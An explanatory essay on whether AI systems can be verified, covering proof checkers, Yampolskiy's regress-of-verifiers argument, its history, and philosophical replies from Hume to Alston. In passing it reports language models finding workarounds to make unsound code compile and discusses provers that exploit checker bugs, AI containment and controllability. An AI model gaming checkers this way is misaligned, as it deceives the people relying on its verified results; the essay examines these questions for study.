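# Unverifiability of AI systems and the infinite regress of verifiers

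## What does it mean to verify a system?

In AI safety, unverifiability is the claim that nobody can establish with certainty that an AI system will behave as it should. Anyone who proves a system safe needs something to check the proof, but the checker may also be faulty, so it seems to need a check of its own, and so on without end. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is the best-known writer to conclude from this that verifying AI systems is impossible. Logicians and software engineers met the same difficulty decades earlier, when they began to hand proofs to computers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

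A verifier is anything that judges whether a claim about a system is true, such as a person, a scientific community, a program or another AI. Human verifiers make mistakes and get tired. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) recalls that an error in a proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for 11 years. It also describes the review of Tom Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. After five years of work, the referees had found no error but said they were only "99% certain" the proof was correct. Hales responded by organising a project to rewrite the whole argument as a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line.

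### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a formal system, which consists of a language, axioms and inference rules. The language determines which strings of symbols count as statements. The axioms are statements that need no justification. The inference rules derive new statements from earlier ones; the most familiar rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a rule from statements higher up. None of this depends on what the statements mean. Trinity College Dublin's *Formal systems* points out that a formal system does not include an interpretation, although people normally care about a system only because it has a useful one.

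A set is decidable if some program can take any candidate and always finish with a correct answer about whether it belongs to the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that the axioms form a decidable set and that a mechanical procedure can recognise a legitimate use of each rule. A program can therefore decide whether any given list of statements is a proof.

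A small example makes this concrete. EPFL's *What is a proof?*, a set of lecture slides, defines a system for propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "if" and "not". Modus ponens is its only rule that takes premises. Its axioms are all the statements that fit one of two patterns, where the arrow means "if … then" and F, G and H stand for any statements at all:

- F → (G → F)
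- (F → (G → H)) → ((F → G) → (F → H))

Teaching material from Oxford University Press contains a proof of "P → P" whose first three lines, in the same notation, are these:

1. P → ((P → P) → P)
2. (P → ((P → P) → P)) → ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P))
3. (P → (P → P)) → (P → P)

A proof checker is a program that takes a finished formal proof and decides whether every step follows the rules. It goes down the list. The annotation on line 1 gives the first axiom pattern, so the checker splits the line at its main arrow and reads F as P. The right half must then have the form G → P, and it does, with P → P as G. Line 2 fits the second pattern if F and H are both P and G is again P → P. The annotation on line 3 gives modus ponens, applied to lines 1 and 2. Here the checker confirms that both lines come earlier in the list, that the part of line 2 before its main arrow matches line 1 symbol for symbol,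 and that the part after it matches line 3. It accepts. If a copying slip had turned the final P of line 3 into a Q, the last comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the proof. (Two more lines finish the job: P → (P → P), which fits the first pattern, and P → P by modus ponens.)

That procedure doesn't explain how anyone came up with line 2. The prover, meaning whatever finds or supplies a proof, had to produce the substitution of P → P for G, while the checker only had to compare strings. This difference grows greatly with scale, because the work of checking depends on the proof in hand, but the search for a proof has no such limit. A program can generate every finite list of statements in turn and check each one. It will eventually reach a proof of the target if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. So a test for being a proof is not a test for being provable.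 In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing the two.

The difficulty of searching for a proof depends on the logic. Paulson (2017) notes in *Computational Logic* that propositional logic is decidable, though the general method is thought to take time exponential in the number of variables. Once the language includes arithmetic, which even simple software specifications need, no procedure can settle every statement. People therefore guide the search by hand, using programs called proof assistants. Hales's project took about 20 person-years of this work. According to Adams, a computer can replay the main text of the resulting proof, about 1.3 billion elementary inference steps, in around five hours, but a large family of inequalities takes about 5,000 more hours of processing.

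In practice, only the checking has to be reliable, so the prover can be a mathematician, a search program or a language model. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, bases its guidance for one widely used proof assistant, *Requirements on the Use of Coq*, on this separation between proving and checking: an error in a search procedure should do no harm, because the checking algorithm examines the result afterwards. In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a small trusted checker faces a potentially untrustworthy party.

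How far we can trust an acceptance depends on soundness. A logic or checker is sound if it never certifies a false statement. The small system above is sound because both axiom patterns are true however one assigns "true" and "false" to the letters, and modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. By induction on the length of the proof, every line of every proof is therefore true. Conversely, a logic or verifier is complete if it certifies every true statement of the relevant kind. (Logicians also call a system complete if it proves, for every statement, either that statement or its negation. For a sound system of arithmetic the two definitions coincide, since one of the pair is always true.) Unsoundness is the more serious failure because an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one will withhold approval from some safe systems, which is annoying and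 perhaps expensive.

### Testing and formal verification

Verifying a system requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. Testing runs the system on some inputs and compares the results with the specification. Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of the system meets the specification on all the inputs the model covers.

Freer and Subramanian give a toy program that rules on requests for access. It reads a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny", from the front. If the first decision is "deny", it answers "deny". If the first is "allow", it drops that decision and continues with the rest. If the list is empty, it answers "deny". The specification is that the program must answer "deny" whenever the list contains a "deny". A tester could try a million lists and become fairly confident that the program meets the specification, but there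 are about 10³⁰ different lists of length 100 alone. The proof covers every length with two short arguments. First, if the "deny" is at the front of the list, the program answers "deny" immediately. Second, if the claim holds for some list, it still holds after one more decision is added to the front, because a "deny" there makes the program answer "deny" immediately, and an "allow" sends it on to the original list.

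The same technique works on production software. Amazon's authorization language, Cedar, has 15,700 lines of production code and a 1,700-line model written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Another 5,700 lines are proofs about the model. According to Freer and Subramanian, this work exposed four bugs that testing had missed. The proofs are about the model, not the production code, so Amazon has good reason to keep running 100 million tests a night to compare the two. Paulson calls it a misconception that formal proof makes testing unnecessary.

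### What a "verified" verdict depends on

Suppose, then, that a proof checker has accepted a proof that some system meets its specification. For the verdict to be right about the actual system, five things must hold:

1. The formal statement says what its authors meant.
2. The logic is sound.
3. The checker correctly implements that logic.
4. The compiler and hardware run the checker faithfully.
5. The mathematical model matches the real system.

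The toy access program illustrates a failure of the first kind. Its theorem is true and its proof is correct, but the program never grants anyone access. Given a list of only "allow" decisions, it removes them step by step until none are left, then returns "deny". The specification covers only the case where someone objects. No checker could have flagged this, because the proof does establish the theorem. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates two questions. A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?" because the question is formal. A person has to answer "What theorem is it?" because that requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, makes the same distinction and lists human error in stating the theorem among the risks that remain after its strictest check.

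Unsound logics have also arisen in practice. Gottlob Frege's project of reducing mathematics to logic ended when Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. A contradiction makes every statement provable, including "this system is safe". The logics in common use today have survived far more scrutiny than Frege's. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs in software, takes the consistency of its logic for granted and adds that an inconsistency would be a much bigger problem for mathematics than for one kernel. That seems right for the standard axioms, but it does not cover a project that adds its own axioms, which Adams lists as a way to make a theory inconsistent without anyone noticing.

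Checkers, by contrast, have been wrong many times. A soundness bug is a programming error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and Adams reports that virtually all proof assistants, including the four most prominent in mathematics, had been unsound in some earlier version. One of Coq's inconsistencies came from how it handled data types with more than 255 constructors, a detail that someone reading the logic would be unlikely to consider. Soundness bugs are still being found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that a malicious program could use to get any statement accepted, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

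The checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Together, the four make up the trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware whose failure could make a false verdict look correct. The parts the checker depends on have faults too. In 1994 an error in the Pentium's division circuitry cost Intel $475 million in recalled chips. Pollack thinks it unlikely that such a fault would cause a checker to accept a bad proof, and not credible that several independent platforms would all make the same mistake, so repeating the check on different machines addresses most of the concern.

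A proof about a system also depends on how well the model fits reality. The seL4 proofs cover the C code and, on some processors, the binary, but they assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, through which an attacker could infer information from how long operations take. Engineers can shorten such a list of assumptions but cannot eliminate it, because some assumption about the physical world always remains. The project's earlier paper, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler, and the developers have since removed that assumption for processors where a tool verifies the compiler's output. Sometimes the assumptions leave a result with little practical value. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*,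 looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program and found a guarantee for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, conditions under which aircraft would have little need of the software.

People with experience of verified software tend to worry more about the statement being proved and the model of the system than about the checker. The seL4 developers advise anyone who doubts their proof to look first at its assumptions about code and hardware. Cook argues that a wrong result gets past a proof assistant only if the wrong proof happens to exploit an unknown bug, which is much less likely than proving the wrong theorem. These are judgements rather than measured rates, and Cook's argument assumes that a wrong proof would exploit a bug only by accident. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes,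 but less so if the prover is an optimiser looking for anything the checker will accept. Freer and Subramanian warn that language models do find workarounds to make code compile even when the reasoning is unsound.

### Who checks the checker?

Pollack argues that verifying a checker, along with the compiler and hardware it depends on, would require another checker that is already trusted. The correctness proof for the whole stack would itself be a formal proof, surely too long for a person to read, so a machine would have to check it. This leads to a regress of verifiers, in which each verifier needs another to verify it. Engineers usually respond by making the part that needs trust small enough for a person to read, or by having the prover supply extra data that makes the check easy.

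The regress bears directly on two items in the list, the correctness of the checker and the faithfulness of the machine that runs it. It also affects the soundness of the logic, since any argument that a logic is sound must use some logic. It has much less to do with whether the statement expresses what its authors meant or whether the model matches the real system. People can misjudge those matters, and others can question their judgement, but another proof checker would not help. Any number of flawless checkers would accept the toy access program's theorem, even though the program turns everyone away.

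## What is the argument that AI systems cannot be verified?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, turned the regress of verifiers into a general claim about proofs, programs and AI systems. He observes that logicians have studied proofs in depth but have paid little attention to whatever checks them, and he proposes a "verifier theory" to study verifiers. So far the theory is mostly a classification of verifiers by what they check (a mathematical proof, a program, a scientific theory or the behaviour of an AI), by kind (from a single mathematician to a superintelligent AI) and by their properties. For example, a probabilistic verifier's confidence rises as it examines more of a proof, while people accept an "axiomatically correct" verifier without justification, as they would an axiom.

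The argument for unverifiability uses little of this. Yampolskiy doesn't number his steps, but they amount to the following:

1. Trust in a proof can be no stronger than trust in the verifier that checked it.
2. Any verifier may be wrong, so another verifier has to check it, and that one may be wrong too.
3. In practice the chain usually ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify today and perhaps nobody ever could.
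4. A verifier cannot end the chain by verifying itself, because an error in it could make it declare itself correct.
5. So nobody can be completely certain that a proof or a program is correct.
6. An AI can serve as a verifier.
7. So AI is unverifiable "and so potentially unsafe".

Yampolskiy's argument depends mainly on the regress, but he also lists other obstacles, including hardware faults, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the length of some proofs (one computer proof from 2016 took up 200 terabytes).

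### Where the argument came from

Most of the argument that AI systems cannot be verified had emerged by 1979 from a dispute about program verification, although Yampolskiy describes unverifiability as folklore that earlier writers had only alluded to. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis began the dispute with *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which predicted that program verification was bound to fail. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process and hardly ever through formal logic. Belief builds gradually as the author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work.

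De Millo and colleagues describe two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The evidence favored the Americans only after a third team found another proof of their result. De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications can't go through a similar process because nobody could bear to read them, so people would have to accept them on faith or not accept them at all.

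De Millo and colleagues trust only one verifier, the mathematical community, and it will not look at the proofs. Their argument does not involve a regress. The regress appeared in November 1979, in readers' letters that Communications of the ACM published as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia imagined a program that verifies other programs in a language called Euclid and is itself written in Euclid. Since important software ought to be verified, someone should run the verifier on itself. Abramson asked whether it would ever finish, and whether anyone would believe it, and why, if it returned "Verified". He also asked whether, if its designers ruled out running it on itself, it would need a "higher level" verifier, which would then need another, "ad infinitum". Abramson described both the endless chain of verifiers and the problem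 with self-verification 37 years before Yampolskiy.

In a letter published alongside Abramson's, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport refused to let "a general election" settle whether a theorem is correct. In a later note on his Communications of the ACM letter, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions, though he admitted that verification had attracted quite a few naive proponents. The prediction by De Millo and colleagues has held up poorly. Some thirty years later, a writer in Communications of the ACM pointed to two Turing Awards for work on formal verification and called their article "misguided". They were right that few people would read the proofs, but people can scrutinize the checker instead, and that scrutiny supports every proof the checker accepts.

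In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published a different objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". As Barwise summarizes it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a proof about an algorithm can be conclusive because an algorithm is an abstract object. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes comes from experience and is never certain. Fetzer therefore called the conclusive verification of abstract objects "absolute" and the inconclusive verification of real machines "relative". The regress follows when the verifier is itself a program on a real machine. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Fetzer asks how we are to verify the verifiers, and says the problem "invites a regress of relative verifications".

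Fetzer's article drew furious replies. Ten researchers, in a letter printed in Communications of the ACM's *Editorial Process Verification* in March 1989, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man because, they said, nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered, with some justification, that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that. Barwise quotes Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". McCarthy (1989) wrote *The Very Idea of Program Verification* to defend the field, but he too described its goal as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases.

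Few people defend that goal today. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection applies only to people who think verification lets us abandon testing completely. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, its unverified configurations and whether its interface is what they intended. Fetzer denied thinking verification was useless. In his reply to the ten researchers, he said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform, and in a later online exchange he insisted he had always accepted it as a branch of applied mathematics. Barwise, from the other side, reached much the same position, that applied mathematics does not generally give absolute certainty but can give deep and justified conviction. The two camps disagreed mostly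 about what the word "verification" implies.

(There is also a very short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that if the specification is trivially true, the proof takes one step. That disposes of the literal claim, though such a proof is no use to anyone.)

McCarthy also answered the regress directly. He argued that if many people are going to use a verifier, it may be worth a great deal of human effort to check that one program. He also thought it worthwhile to have the verifier check proofs about itself. He conceded that this isn't conclusive in principle, but he thought a bug was unlikely to be of the specific kind that makes a verifier wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. Like Cook's argument about wrong proofs, this covers accidents but not deliberate deception.

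The sources closest to Yampolskiy's wording are more recent. He quotes the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues, who write that if another agent must check each checker, we eventually run out of agents, and "in principle, they could all have made a mistake!" In *Mechanizing Proof*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asks whether a strict notion of formal proof would require someone to verify the proving software too, and recalls Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the point to AI in 2013. He warned readers not to take phrases such as "provably friendly" as a 100% guarantee, because we can never be completely certain that our formal reasoning contains no errors. These arguments all concern what is possible in principle, and Muehlhauser's warning about how to describe a safety proof is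 no reason to stop looking for one.

### What the premises support

When someone says that AI systems are unverifiable, they could mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

- **No absolute certainty.** Nobody can be completely certain that an AI system is safe.
- **No high confidence.** Nobody can even be highly confident of it on the strength of a proof.
- **No useful safety proof.** Proofs about AI systems are not worth having.

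The premises do establish that there is no absolute certainty, even without an infinite regress, because certainty is lost as soon as the first verifier might be wrong. The regress adds that no later verifier can restore it, since each of them might be wrong as well.

Yampolskiy's premises do not establish that high confidence is out of reach. That depends on how often verifiers are wrong and how often they make the same mistake, and the premises include only the possibility of error. A checker that errs once in a billion proofs satisfies them as well as one that errs every other time. Calculating how doubt adds up along a chain of checks takes probability theory and numbers that the argument does not contain.

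Yampolskiy writes that further checking brings an "asymptotically increasing probability of correctness", and in his conclusion he says that probabilistic verification should be able to give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If that is right, we can have high confidence if we spend enough on verification. In the earlier debate, J. van den Bos, another of the letter writers in Communications of the ACM, thought it meaningless to attach a probability to a proof, and preferred to say that we rely on a proof until something better replaces it. But his view doesn't support pessimism about AI either, since he thought the same was true of every empirical theory.

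The first premise is also too strong as stated. Trust in a particular proof may be limited by trust in whatever checked it, but a theorem can be trusted for other reasons. After the third team of topologists reported, mathematicians had more reason to believe the American result than any one proof or referee had given them. Trust in a theorem doesn't depend on a single chain of verifiers if it has been proved in two separate ways, or if engineers have relied on it for decades without trouble.

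A further reason to read the argument in its weakest form is that Yampolskiy applies it to itself, writing in his acknowledgements that it is "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". This is consistent if unverifiability means a lack of certainty. But if the regress ruled out high confidence in anything checked by fallible people, it would also rule out high confidence in Yampolskiy's paper, which five people proofread. A reader who uses the argument to dismiss a machine-checked safety proof therefore can't put much weight on the argument itself, which has been checked far less.

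The conclusion that safety proofs are useless requires a premise about how much assurance is enough. Without that premise, the conclusion looks wrong, because a proof can be very useful without making anyone certain. For example, the four bugs that Amazon's proof work exposed would have been worth finding even if the proof checker had later turned out to have a bug. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, rejects the common view that people who verify a program know nothing until the last step of the proof and everything after it.

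### From "a verifier" to "AI"

Steps 6 and 7 apply the argument to AI. Yampolskiy writes that AI cannot be verified because "AI itself can serve as a verifier", and he has already shown that verifiers cannot be verified. This inference is weak for several reasons.

Even if no verifier can be verified, it follows only that AI systems that act as verifiers can't be, and many AI systems don't verify anything. Yampolskiy could reply that a sufficiently general AI *could* act as a verifier whether or not anyone uses it as one. But whether this matters depends on what we are trying to verify about the AI. Suppose the specification of an AI assistant is that it never transfers money without its owner's approval. The regress gives us a reason to doubt the assistant's verdicts if we ask it to check proofs, but those verdicts have no bearing on whether it transfers money without approval.

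The step about AI verifiers is also unnecessary. If the regress removes certainty from every proof, it already removes certainty from proofs about AI systems, along with proofs about calculators and sorting routines. That conclusion is sound, but it gives us no reason to think AI is harder to verify than other software.

In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) allows that a program that plays tic-tac-toe and never learns can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". Yet the regress applies to that program too, because the person or program that checks its source code could make a mistake. If "verified" means "certain", then the tic-tac-toe program isn't verified. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense, in which the program can be verified despite the regress. In that sense, if a more advanced AI can't be verified,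 the regress isn't the reason.

Advanced AI must therefore differ in some other way, and the 2016 paper offers some candidates. One comes from Gerwin Klein, one of the seL4 developers, who remarked that you cannot verify the safety of a system that can have "truly unexpected behaviour", since you don't know what it will do. That is true if the behaviour can be unexpected in every respect, but a system can be unpredictable in some ways and not in others. For example, nobody can predict each move of a strong chess program, or they could play as well as it does. But if a short routine rejects every illegal move before it reaches the board, you can still prove that the program never makes an illegal move.

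Yampolskiy also cites Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh, who warn that it may be impossible to say precisely which features of the environment a model of an AI system must include, let alone to model everything the environment might do. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns the specification and the match between model and world, so it would remain even if we had a perfect proof checker. Finally, Yampolskiy proposes that capability and control are a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it. This trade-off may well describe many real systems, but he does not derive it, so it remains a conjecture.

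### The stronger claim

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper supplies the missing premise about how much assurance is enough. He argues that the best we can hope for is "safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not good enough when the survival of humanity is at stake. For existential risks, he says, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yampolskiy (2022) repeats the claim about safer AI and the tic-tac-toe example in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, and he discusses the theme again at length in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

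With this premise added, it follows that safety proofs are not worth having, or at least that they can't serve their most important purpose. But the premise is hard to accept. In the same paper, Yampolskiy describes the usual case for AI safety research: even a small chance of an astronomically bad outcome deserves serious attention. By that reasoning, a proof that cut the chance of catastrophe from one in ten to one in a thousand would be enormously valuable. Yampolskiy thinks the chance is not small, which makes reducing it even more valuable.

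A more careful version of the argument would be that some risk is tolerable, but no achievable proof would reduce the risk from a superintelligent AI to a tolerable level. That could be true, but it depends on how good our checkers, specifications and models can get, which the regress doesn't settle. It also conflicts with the promise that we can have as much assurance as we are willing to commit resources to, unless reaching a tolerable level would take more resources than we could ever commit.

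Another argument in the 2020 paper doesn't depend on the regress. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, such as being safe. Yampolskiy accepts the standard reply that engineers don't have to verify an arbitrary program because they can design one that can be verified, but he doubts that they will. A large machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100, or 1%. He estimates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, there is only about a 9% chance that the first general AI will be designed with safety in mind from the start. This is a rough guess about who will build AI and what they will care about. Even if it is right, the likely neglect of verification is a reason for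 developers to change what they do, but it isn't evidence that verification is impossible.

Others have drawn less sweeping conclusions from the argument. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider lists unverifiability as one of five reasons why nobody can completely contain a superintelligent AI. Complete control would mean predicting everything the AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues for unverifiability from Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's results that limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, and concludes that we can verify the safety of such an AI only probabilistically. Haider infers from this that no method of containment can be foolproof, but still recommends formal verification, together with runtime monitoring and human oversight, to reduce risks to a manageable level.

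## Does an endless chain of checks destroy confidence?

If any verifier may be wrong, as Yampolskiy assumes, certainty is impossible. Whether we must also give up ordinary confidence is a separate question. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume presented an argument that we must. If the argument works, a long enough series of checks would leave us with no reason to believe any proof, however good the checkers were.

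### Hume's argument

Hume starts with mathematics. The rules of a demonstrative science are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so each piece of reasoning needs a second judgement as a "check or controul" on the first. This second judgement draws on a record of how often our reasoning has been right or wrong. Merchants with long accounts, for example, trust the layout of the books and the accountant's experience more than the certainty of arithmetic. Even adding two numbers is not fully certain, because a long addition is a series of short ones, and if every short one were certain, the total would be certain too, which it is not.

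This much is hard to dispute, but the second judgement is also fallible. Suppose an accountant lowers her confidence in a total because she remembers past mistakes. Her estimate of how often she makes mistakes may also be wrong, so Hume would have her lower her confidence again. That correction is open to the same doubt, and so on forever. Hume holds that nothing finite can survive an infinite number of reductions, so the process ends in "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

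Hume did not believe this conclusion, and he thought nobody ever had. He held that we can't help judging, just as we can't help breathing. After a round or two of doubt, the mind has to strain, and further doubts lose their influence on it. He used the argument to show that belief owes more to feeling than to reasoning, since reasoning alone would have destroyed it. This may explain why people stay confident, but it doesn't show that they should. Growing tired of doubting a checker doesn't give an engineer a reason to trust it.

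The arithmetic is wrong as stated, because an endless series of reductions need not bring a number down to zero. If you take a quarter away from 1, then a ninth of what remains, then a sixteenth of what remains, and continue with 1/25, 1/36 and so on, the result never falls below one half. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) note in *Fading Foundations*, a book about infinite chains of justification, that the philosopher W. V. Quine made this point about infinite products in his 1946 lectures on Hume.

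Hume also assumes that every new doubt lowers confidence, but an estimate of one's own reliability can be too low as well as too high. If the accountant thinks it equally likely that she gets 98% or 100% of her totals right, her confidence in the next total should be 99%, the same as if she were sure she gets 99% right. A successful check is usually a reason for more confidence. Hume himself says that a mathematician grows more confident every time he runs over his proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it.

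### The ancient trilemma

Greek sceptics set out the structure of the problem some 1,700 years before Hume. Scholars usually credit Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century AD, though we know the argument from Sextus Empiricus. Someone who is asked for the reason behind a claim, and then for the reason behind each further reason, can go on giving reasons without end, argue in a circle, or stop at something for which they offer no reason. According to Sextus, none of these supports the original claim. With verifiers, the options are to keep adding verifiers, let a checker verify itself, or stop at a person or program that nobody has verified.

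The sceptics recommended suspending judgement, although they were willing to keep acting on appearances and custom. Other philosophers have defended each of the three options. Aristotle accepted a stopping point because he thought we understand some things without demonstration. Philosophers who agree with him are called foundationalists. Coherentists deny that justification runs along a single chain, and hold that beliefs support each other as parts of a whole system. The usual objection, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, is that a good realistic novel is also coherent, even though it isn't true. Around 2000 Peter Klein began to defend the endless chain, a position called infinitism.

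Engineers do stop somewhere, and they can have a reason for stopping there even if it isn't conclusive. For example, many people may have read a short program and used it for years. A sceptic can object that if engineers have a reason, the chain continues, and if they have none, the choice is arbitrary. The sceptic can also ask why we should trust the program's readers, and the answer will again be inconclusive. The trilemma therefore shows that no chain of reasons ends in a guarantee, but we can't infer from it how much confidence remains.

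### The Tortoise's demand

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found a regress inside a single step of a proof. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides are therefore the same length.

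The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but points out that it could still not accept Z unless it also accepted D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. D leads to E in the same way, and months later the narrator finds them a thousand and one steps in, with several million to go.

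Every premise the Tortoise asks for is true, but adding them all still doesn't get Achilles to the conclusion. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* gives the usual diagnosis, which is that a logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The philosopher Peter Winch, in a passage quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

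A proof checker avoids the Tortoise's trap in this way. It applies modus ponens by comparing strings, without first looking for a premise that permits the step. If its designers replaced the rule with an axiom stating modus ponens, the checker could no longer derive anything from that axiom, or from most others. So Carroll's regress is a good reason not to demand that every rule first appear as a premise, but it is no reason to distrust proofs. We can still ask whether the rule is a good one and whether the machine follows it correctly, and Hume's doubts apply to both questions.

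### Being justified and showing it

A different reply is that the regress of justification "never gets started," as Alston puts it in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*. Sextus argued that we need a criterion to tell truth from falsehood, and then another criterion to judge the first. Alston answers a version of this argument by distinguishing a belief, say that a theorem is true, from the belief that one is justified in holding it. For someone to be justified in believing the theorem, their belief has to meet a valid standard, but they don't have to know that it does. They need that knowledge only to be justified in believing that they are justified. The same reply works at every level.

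He compares this to food, which nourishes you because of what is in it, whether or not you know it isn't made of cardboard. He also distinguishes being justified from showing that you are. His dog knows a walk is coming because it sees him get out the leash, though it could never defend the inference.

If reliability is the standard for justification, an engineer who believes a theorem because a sound checker accepted it can be justified even if nobody has verified the checker. So an unverified verifier at the end of a chain doesn't automatically make everything below it worthless.

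The sceptic has a good reply: a second engineer could have the same manuals, test results and track record to go on, but a checker with an undiscovered soundness bug. The first engineer is justified and the second isn't, and neither can tell which of them she is. The sceptic can grant Alston's distinction and still ask which engineer we are. *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* makes the related complaint that rationalists who escape the sceptic this way end up relying on faith, even if it is faith in reason. Alston took up the problem in a later paper, *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), which examined the circularity people often fall into when they try to justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable, and reached a mostly optimistic conclusion.

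The distinction refutes the claim that an unverified checker can't justify anything, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow a system based on a proof. Safety decisions depend mostly on what people can show, so the regulator needs some estimate of how likely the checker is to be wrong.

### What the probabilities add up to

In 1929 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that if every probable claim rested on another merely probable claim, without end, the probability of the first would fall to zero. He multiplied the probabilities along the chain, and the product of infinitely many fractions is usually zero. Russell made the same argument independently in 1948. According to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, both men left out a term. Hans Reichenbach pointed this out to Russell in a letter, and Russell conceded the error within a month. Lewis doubted that the correction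 would help and challenged Reichenbach to produce an endless chain that gave a probability other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without producing one, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg have since supplied several.

The missing term covers the case in which a claim is true even though its support has failed. Take a claim that a checker has accepted, and let

- q be the probability that the checker is sound,
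- a be the probability that the claim is true if the checker is sound,
- b be the probability that the claim is true if the checker is faulty.

The probability p that the claim is true is then

p = aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q.

Lewis and Russell kept only the term *aq*. The full formula is a theorem of probability theory and holds even if the checkers aren't independent. In practice *a* is slightly below 1, because even a sound checker may run on a processor that makes a mistake.

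Now suppose that a second checker has accepted a proof that the first is sound, and a third has accepted a proof that the second is. If a and b are the same at each level, we can replace q by the same formula one level up, and then do so again:

p = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + (a − b)³q₃,

where q₃ is the probability that the third checker is sound. Each extra level multiplies the last term by another factor of a − b. As long as a − b is less than 1, that term shrinks towards nothing, and the others form a geometric series whose sum is

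b/(1 − a + b).

Achilles makes the same point at the start of Carroll's dialogue, when he explains that he finished a racecourse made of infinitely many distances because they kept getting smaller.

With a = 0.9999 and b = 0.9, the endless chain gives 0.9/0.9001, or about 0.9999. The third checker has a weight of 0.0999³, or about 0.001, so if we went from being sure it was faulty to being sure it was sound, p would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this shrinking influence of more distant checkers "fading foundations".

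Hume's result appears when b = 0. Then p = aq, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself forever tends to zero. So confidence vanishes only if a claim has no chance of being true when its checker is faulty. This assumption is far too pessimistic for honest mistakes. For example, the Coq bug involving data types with more than 255 constructors did not threaten a correct proof that used only smaller types.

A high limit can still mislead, because real chains are short. The table keeps a at 0.9999 and varies b. Its last column gives p for a chain that stops at a third checker, which has only a 50% chance of being sound.

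| b | Limit of the endless chain | Weight of the third checker | p if the third checker is 50% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.9994 |
| 0.01 | 0.9901 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |

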